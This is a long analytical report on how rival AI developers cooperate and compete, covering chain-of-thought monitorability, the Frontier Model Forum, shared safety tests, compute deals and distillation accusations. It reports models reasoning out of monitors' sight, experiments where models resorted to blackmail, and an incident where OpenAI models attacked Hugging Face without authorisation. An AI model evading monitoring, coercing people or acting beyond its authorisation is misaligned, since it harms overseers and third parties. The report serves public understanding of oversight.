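OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally trained against their models' chain of thought (CoT). *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least Anthropic's second such incident. OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It said it still aims to avoid the practice.

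*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by a reviewer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused. An agreement between rivals would be hard to police because, as these accidents show, a company can break its own rule without noticing. The accidents do not show either company abandoning restraint to get ahead.

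### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September it released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the system card. Astra could do far more without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of tasks it could complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The reasoning it did write was shorter and more often left out what a monitor needed, and Astra had more control over what it wrote.

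OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security and safety restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitoring covers the model's actions and reasoning.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if Astra used a looped design, as reported, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The joint paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them, all of which OpenAI did, but it set no red line. A company can therefore follow the paper's requests and still release a model that is much harder to monitor.

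Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that the people arguing about Astra had written the warning together. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Another, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, called Astra's ability to solve hard maths problems without visible reasoning "extremely concerning", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). A third, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

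OpenAI's researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI showed real restraint by giving up some of the savings from a cheaper design. But Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reported architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much it gave up, if anything.

Changes in architecture are only one cause of the decline. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without text as they get better at predicting text, which is the basic aim of their early training. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging"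 to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. Some of the decline would probably happen even to a developer with no competitors, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to rivals defecting from a bargain.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable worked in several settings, including on models whose monitorability had already fallen. It is not yet clear how well the gains survive further training.

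OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said where the limit is. Astra's release went ahead despite heavy criticism, which leads Davies and Bearman to suggest that a company's reputation may not be enough to protect monitorability. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns the reporting that the joint paper asked for into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A company can still report a bad score and release the model. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly objected to relying on monitoring because "detection is not prevention".

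### Safety tests that rivals can use

Companies also help one another by releasing the tests they use. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced SHADE-Arena, the set of sabotage tasks it used in that year's cross-evaluation. Anthropic's *SHADE-Arena* says the company hopes such tests will help to spot dangerous capabilities before models are deployed.

OpenAI has used a competitor's test to measure how easily its models can be monitored. Guan and colleagues included a version in their test suite, and OpenAI ran it again on Astra. The results were some of the evidence that OpenAI's best model had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI published them. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in April 2026 of most of its own test data and the code for its score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report results on LinuxArena, another shared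 test environment.

Rival developers have made less visible use of other releases. Anthropic also published the code for its June 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, in which models resorted to blackmail, but there is little public evidence that rivals use it in their own safety reports. Google DeepMind reports the readability of its models' reasoning on a scale close to the one Davies and Bearman recommend, while OpenAI and Anthropic define readability differently.

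No contract required Anthropic or OpenAI to release these tests, and each company's rivals could use them without giving anything back. This is only weak evidence against a pure war of all against all, because a good sabotage test doesn't help a rival build a more capable model, and the developer of a widely used test gains some influence over what the industry measures. The companies also share the cost of some outside research through the AI Safety Fund.

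### What the companies keep to themselves

Developers are less open with research that makes models more capable. In April 2025, three months before the joint paper, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a need to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers could not be published at all, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models.

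One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, a rival, later used it to build ChatGPT. Yet the researcher's laboratory supplied more authors to the joint paper than any other organisation.

Companies seem to share what protects everyone and keep what gives them an edge. This fits most of the record, in which they share tests for sabotage freely but keep new architectures secret. It also explains why safety researchers at rival companies could write a paper together without needing anyone's permission to reveal a product plan.

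The explanation works less well when the same information is useful for both safety and competition. Raw reasoning helps outsiders check a model's safety, but competitors could train their own models on it. Architectural details would help show whether a model needs to write its reasoning down, but they would also help rivals build a cheaper model. Companies mostly keep such information secret but make exceptions for outsiders they trust. Some developers let METR, the outside evaluator, see raw reasoning under agreed terms. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural details with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of leaks.

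Companies also protect written reasoning for their own sake. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, acting without authorisation, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators relied on the models' reasoning to work out what had happened. OpenAI says its monitoring would probably have caught the attack if the monitoring had been running. A developer that uses thousands of agents in its own business has a selfish reason to keep their reasoning readable, whatever its rivals do. That reason may last longer than goodwill, but it competes directly with the savings from designs that leave less reasoning to read.

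## The Frontier Model Forum, shared standards and trade between rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-tests in 2025 lasted a few weeks, and the joint paper on written reasoning was not binding. The Frontier Model Forum is a longer-running attempt at cooperation among rivals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*.

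### Who pays, who decides and who is missing

Under American tax law, the Forum is a non-profit business association, although it says it does not lobby. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum is small, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025. The report lists six board members, one from each company. Four have titles in policy or public affairs, and none has a research title.

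At the launch, the founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board. So the companies that build the models both fund the Forum and make its decisions.

The Forum's *Membership* lists the requirements for joining. A company must be able to build or deploy frontier models, which the Forum defines as general-purpose models that outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It must publish guidelines for handling severe risks and show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

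xAI and DeepSeek are not members. Both could probably pass the capability test, since a model only has to beat those that have been on the market for a year. xAI uses some of the Forum's work anyway: xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the Forum's best practices, including its advice on red-teaming. A non-member can read the Forum's papers for free, but it does not get the private warnings that members send one another.

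### How the warnings work

In March 2025, all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and arrange legal protection. It had also tried some less sensitive exchanges, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its models.

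A member can use the agreement when it has information in one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or a way of poisoning its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A member might share the identity of a likely attacker or the technical traces of an attack.
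- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The member passes the information on through the Forum's confidential, members-only channel. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients to listed uses, such as improving their defences, designing safety tests or generating training data to close a known safety gap. They may not use a rival's warning simply to build a better product.

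That last restriction is probably hardest to enforce in the third category. If Anthropic tells Google that an unreleased Claude model can find a new class of software flaw, Google's researchers learn that this is possible and roughly how far ahead Anthropic is, and they can't forget it when they return to Gemini. Warning a rival about a jailbreak reveals much less.

The Forum keeps the contents of the exchanges confidential, understandably, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Confidentiality also makes the agreement itself harder to assess. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't see how the agreement will be enforced, "if at all". The commenter is still glad the Forum exists, and thinks companies may be more willing to share sensitive safety research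 privately than to publish it.

The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" members to share information, so a company that discovers a flaw in a rival's model can probably keep quiet without breaking any promise. The agreement gives companies like Alder and Birch, the two developers in the earlier hypothetical case, a safe way to warn each other, but it doesn't require Alder to warn Birch, let alone delay a launch while Birch fixes its model.

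### What the members have shared

In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for *dual-use prompts*, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

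The issue brief of May 2026 goes a little further and says that the shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it does not describe any of them. Without helping attackers, the Forum could publish the number of warnings, how many members had sent at least one, and how long recipients usually took to fix a flaw. Without figures like these, it is impossible to tell whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two share most of the information and the rest only receive it. That difference is important for judging whether rivals return cooperation.

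The brief separates this kind of sharing from *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. The Forum warns against rules that would attach reporting duties to membership of a sharing group, arguing that companies would then share less. This is plausible, but companies that dislike reporting duties would be expected to argue the same.

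In February the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it still said it was working towards this. The law may be part of the difficulty, even among members. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law.

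### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders and four philanthropic donors (Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations) also paid into a fund for outside research, which the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* dates to October 2023. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum then took over. The fund is now less independent of the companies because their own association manages the grants.

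The annual report puts the fund's size at $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the second group came from over 100 proposals. The recipients in that group include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch scheming by AI agents, and a University of Toronto project on whether sanctions can regulate groups of AI systems.

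Some of the money has produced tests that every developer can use. SecureBio used its grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon.

For the companies, though, the sums are tiny. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is delivered in December 2026, as TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports. At that rate, the entire fund would cover less than three hours. The research may well be valuable, but a contribution this small is very weak evidence of what a company would give up for safety.

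### Papers or constraints

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Five of the briefs have "preliminary" in their titles. They define terms, sort safety tests into types and describe what members already do. Someone could understandably conclude that the Forum publishes papers but does not constrain its members.

OpenAI's release of the hard-to-monitor GPT-6 Astra lends this criticism some support. It came eight months after the Forum published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, and the Forum's published criteria gave the other five members no say in it. The closest the criteria come to a constraint is requiring a review process that could delay a release, but each company runs its own process and decides what counts as a good enough reason. The criteria also don't specify what happens to a member that stops meeting them.

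Meserole's testimony is more favourable. He credits the Forum with setting up the sharing channel, pioneering ways to manage risk and allocating more than $10 million for research. The Forum's annual report says it played a "key role" in developing safety frameworks, the published rules that link a model's capabilities to safeguards. One of the Forum's briefs describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

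It is hard to know how much credit the Forum deserves for this. Its members would have had reasons to write safety frameworks without it, and a brief that records their consensus is not evidence that anyone changed course to reach it. The sharing channel is a better answer to the critics, because a company can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard about. If the Forum's account is accurate, some models are safer because a competitor passed on a warning. That would be real cooperation, even though every company remains free to build and release what it likes.

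The Forum has also survived bad relations between its members. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in it after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, and through the public insults of 2026. If the three-year funding commitment applied to the founders, it ran out in July 2026, yet all four were still endorsing the Forum's work in November. But members give up little by staying, and leaving would look bad, so this is only mild evidence that their cooperation can withstand pressure. Three of the founders seem to want something stronger. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

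### Standards that rivals share

In November 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. An assessor scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The combined scores determine its tier.

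Without a common scale, two companies can look at the same jailbreak and disagree about whether it is an emergency. They may also spend time fixing harmless jailbreaks while a dangerous one remains unfixed. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes statements of support from five of the six members. Meta's is missing, though that may not be significant. The announcement doesn't commit anyone to publish ratings or to fix severe jailbreaks by a deadline. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December.

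Rivals have cooperated more on standards that help them sell products. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to look after shared tools for AI agents. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for giving coding agents instructions for a particular project. Block, a payments company, contributed an open-source agent called goose. Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined as members.

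A common protocol reduces the work of connecting models to tools. Suppose five developers each want their model to work with the same 1,000 tools. If every pairing of a model and a tool needs its own connector, someone has to write 5,000 of them. With a shared protocol, each model and each tool has to support it only once, for a total of 1,005 implementations. Anthropic gains because more tools work with Claude, and OpenAI gains because it doesn't have to persuade a thousand software companies to support a second protocol. Neutral ownership of the protocol also reassures rivals that Anthropic can't change the rules to suit itself.

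Hobbes's argument about broken promises hardly applies here. A developer that abandoned the protocol would mostly hurt itself, because its model would lose access to tools that its competitors could still use. Each company therefore has good reason to keep cooperating whether or not it trusts the others. A promise to delay a dangerous model is different, because a company can gain by breaking it while its rivals keep theirs. The Agentic AI Foundation shows that developers are not literally in a war of all against all, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals can restrain one another.

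### Rivals as shareholders and suppliers

Far more money passes between rivals through ordinary business. Google's Gemini competes directly with Claude, yet Google is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers. After Anthropic's planned share offering, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to the filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The shares would generally carry no votes. Google also has an option to buy another $10 billion of shares at the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

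Anthropic runs some of its models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic also depends on cloud companies to reach customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026).

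SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a more surprising supplier. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic most of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, for $1.25 billion a month. A month later it signed a similar contract with Google. 董 reports in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元* that Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 processors, or roughly $30 billion if the contract runs to term. The same article repeats reports that xAI had been training its own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic and SpaceX therefore did business during what looks like a serious breach of trust.

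SpaceX did this out of self-interest. It had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, partly because the chips did not match, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). xAI gave up little by renting out a building that Grok couldn't use well. But the business has grown since then. The agreements with Anthropic now run to 2029 and could be worth up to $120.5 billion. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Elon Musk warned engineers that wasting processors could get them fired, because customers would pay billions for the same capacity. SpaceX is now renting its rivals computing power that its own researchers could use.

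### What courts can enforce

These contracts show that rivals can do business with each other, which would refute Hobbes's picture if it ruled out all such dealings. But courts enforce the contracts, and they can't enforce restraint that nobody has promised. Anthropic can reserve capacity years ahead, and its supplier can build the data centres, because either could sue if the other failed to deliver or pay.

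The exit terms roughly indicate how much SpaceX and Anthropic rely on each other beyond what the law requires. After a fixed period, either company can end their agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either company could have left by early November 2026 under the June terms, but that the October terms allow no notice before January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Both companies therefore agreed to depend on each other for longer. This could reflect growing trust, but Anthropic also badly needed the capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* says the company "scrambled" to keep up with demand.

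Shareholdings give rivals a more lasting reason to want each other to succeed. Google's 13.7% of Anthropic would be worth $137 billion if Anthropic were worth a trillion dollars, and Google would lose a lot of money if Anthropic collapsed. That makes an all-out fight between them less attractive, but it doesn't make either company more careful, because a shareholder usually profits when a company grows faster. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

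Trade between rivals may therefore make restraint more expensive. A company that owes at least $276 billion for computing power, whether or not it uses it, needs a great deal of revenue. If it delays a new model, it can still use the machines to run older ones, but it may lose customers while its payments stay the same. The contracts also give suppliers power over their competitors. From 2027, SpaceX could refuse to keep renting to Anthropic unless Anthropic met certain safety conditions, so a rival would enforce them instead of a state. SpaceX could also give notice shortly before an important launch, to help Grok catch up.

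## Accusations that rivals copied models through their outputs

Anthropic's terms of service, which it invoked against OpenAI in July 2025, forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of doing this on a very large scale, and in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to stop it.

### How distillation works

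In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model (the "teacher"), records its answers, and trains another model (the "student") to give the same ones. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's parameters, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* is the teacher's answer to it, *N* is the number of questions, and *p* is the probability that the student would give that answer. If that probability is 10%, the question adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises it to 50%, the question adds only 0.7. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes too.

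Copying a model is cheap because the original developer has already paid for the hard part, finding out what kind of reasoning leads to good answers. But the copy is trained only on the answers its developer collected. A million answers to programming questions contain very few refusals to help with a biological weapon, which is why Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

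Accusers also use the word "distillation" more broadly than its definition suggests. Some of the requests that Anthropic complains about were for Claude to grade another model's answers or write practice tasks for it.

### When it is ordinary and when it breaks the rules

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Meta openly described its use of distillation when it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

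Distilling another developer's model can break that developer's terms. According to Particle News, OpenAI bars customers from using its models' outputs to build competing ones. Google told TechInformed that distillation violates its terms and could lead to legal action. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer breaks its rules just by using the model there.

Distilling a rival's model can breach the developer's terms without being a crime. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that this is why American companies have lobbied instead of suing. US export controls did not cover distillation as of June, according to Fortune (2026). Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is a crime regardless of what the customer does with the model's answers. Anthropic says that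 unauthorised distillation typically involves this kind of fraud, so its accusations don't depend entirely on the unsettled question of whether distillation itself is legal.

### The accusations

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

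Google published its own findings the same day. It had identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. According to TechBriefly (2026), it blamed private companies and researchers around the world but named no suspect. In testimony to Congress in April, Mahmood nevertheless listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms.

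Anthropic made a much more specific accusation on 23 February, saying that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for over 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators accusing people affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives these totals for five of them:

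| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

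On an average day in those two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent Claude more than five times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in the entire February report. The daily averages assume that activity lasted for the whole period.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from their own models. If so, those customers didn't know which company was handling their data. Some of it was sensitive, including login details for a Russian government database.

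### The replies and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, nor did Alibaba when asked about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek had addressed the subject of copying in September 2025, when it published a paper on R1 in *Nature*. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been exposed to AI-generated text on the web.

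The most direct rebuttal in the Chinese press came from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes him as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusation is an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is indeed common, but that doesn't answer the charge of fraud. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors.

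Others found the complaint hypocritical. Fortune (2026) noted in February that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over its use of their books. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it is not evidence about whether MiniMax opened the accounts.

The evidence comes mostly from the accusers' own records. Anthropic says it identified the companies it accused from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, it says, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It also says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An outsider would need Anthropic's records to confirm these claims.

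The case against MiniMax relies a little more on public facts. Anthropic says it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published product plans. It also says that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. The release dates are public, but only Anthropic and MiniMax have the traffic data.

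The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the companies' claims in a joint advisory on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. As the main US agencies for signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement, they may have sources that the companies lack. But Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation, so it may not be fully independent of their claims.

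The advisory also contains an error in its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The original R1 can't have been trained on either one's outputs. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have confused versions or dates, but the error is a reason to be careful with the rest of the list.

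It is also unclear how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy, while Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in a large model's early training, but good examples are worth far more in later stages. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

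Anthropic has a stake in how much of China's AI progress is attributed to copying, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed, and that argument is stronger if more of the progress comes from copying.

### Why one company may miss it

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, based on 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say how long they had lasted, but over three months this would be seven or eight a day, which is not unusual for a programmer. The figures in the Alibaba letter work out at about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. These are averages, so some accounts may have been much busier. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts,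 or roughly 850 each, which is far easier to notice.

The requests can also look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with the reasoning shown, which any business might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that seem coordinated.

A company that sees only its own traffic has to choose between missing copiers and banning honest customers. Suppose it has 10,000 heavy users, of whom 100 are copying its model, and a warning sign appears for 60% of the copiers and 5% of everyone else. The sign flags 60 copiers and 495 honest customers. Only 11% of the flagged customers are copiers, so banning them all would mostly harm honest customers.

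Now suppose that all 10,000 also use two other companies' models, that the copiers copy those as well, and that each company checks for the sign separately. About 22 copiers will show it at all three companies, but only about one honest customer will. A customer whom all three have flagged is a copier about 95% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that one company's false alarms are independent of another's. In practice, an honest customer with odd habits would probably look odd to everyone, so pooling would help less than this.)

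One company's records can also contain evidence of a campaign aimed mainly at a competitor. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to grade answers it was collecting from another American developer's best model.

### What the companies did in April 2026

On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and later accounts, such as Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), repeated Bloomberg's. Anthropic had said publicly in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, so the April effort probably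 extended an existing one.

The companies had much to gain from stopping unauthorised copying. US officials estimated that it costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profits every year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

Little is known about the results of this sharing. The companies have not published how many warnings each of them sent, or how many accounts they closed because of a rival's warning. The largest copying campaigns Anthropic has recorded came after April, so the sharing did not end the practice. But the sharing was meant to improve detection, so the higher numbers could reflect better detection, more copying or both.

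Just Security is more critical, and uses distillation as a case study of how fear of antitrust law stops developers from coordinating properly. It also points out that no smaller companies belong to the Forum. xAI is not a member either, although the three agencies' September advisory lists versions of Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied. Three of the largest companies had started comparing data five months before the advisory, but the agencies still saw a need to recommend that companies do so across model providers and cloud platforms.

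### What governments have done

In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo that singled out China among foreign actors running distillation campaigns. He warned that such campaigns let these actors remove safety protections and sell seemingly comparable products for much less, as ASIS International reports. A presidential memorandum in June called for partnerships with companies to protect advanced models from malicious distillation, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. The September advisory recommended better detection and more sharing, and suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training.

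These measures mostly encourage American developers to defend themselves, and none of them punishes the accused companies. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

American companies do not agree on how far the government should go. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter defending open-weight models. Its signatories call distillation "a widely used technique" and ask for targeted remedies against unlawful extraction instead of "sweeping restrictions". The copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Meta, Amazon, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google as signatories. The last two are among the three companies that share information about copiers. The third, Anthropic,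 did not sign, as Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) noted at the time. Caixin Global presents the letter as pushback against the campaign by OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI's signature complicates that account.

### American developers copy one another too

On 30 April 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. According to press reports collected by TechRound, Musk answered that "generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies" and said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to that point.

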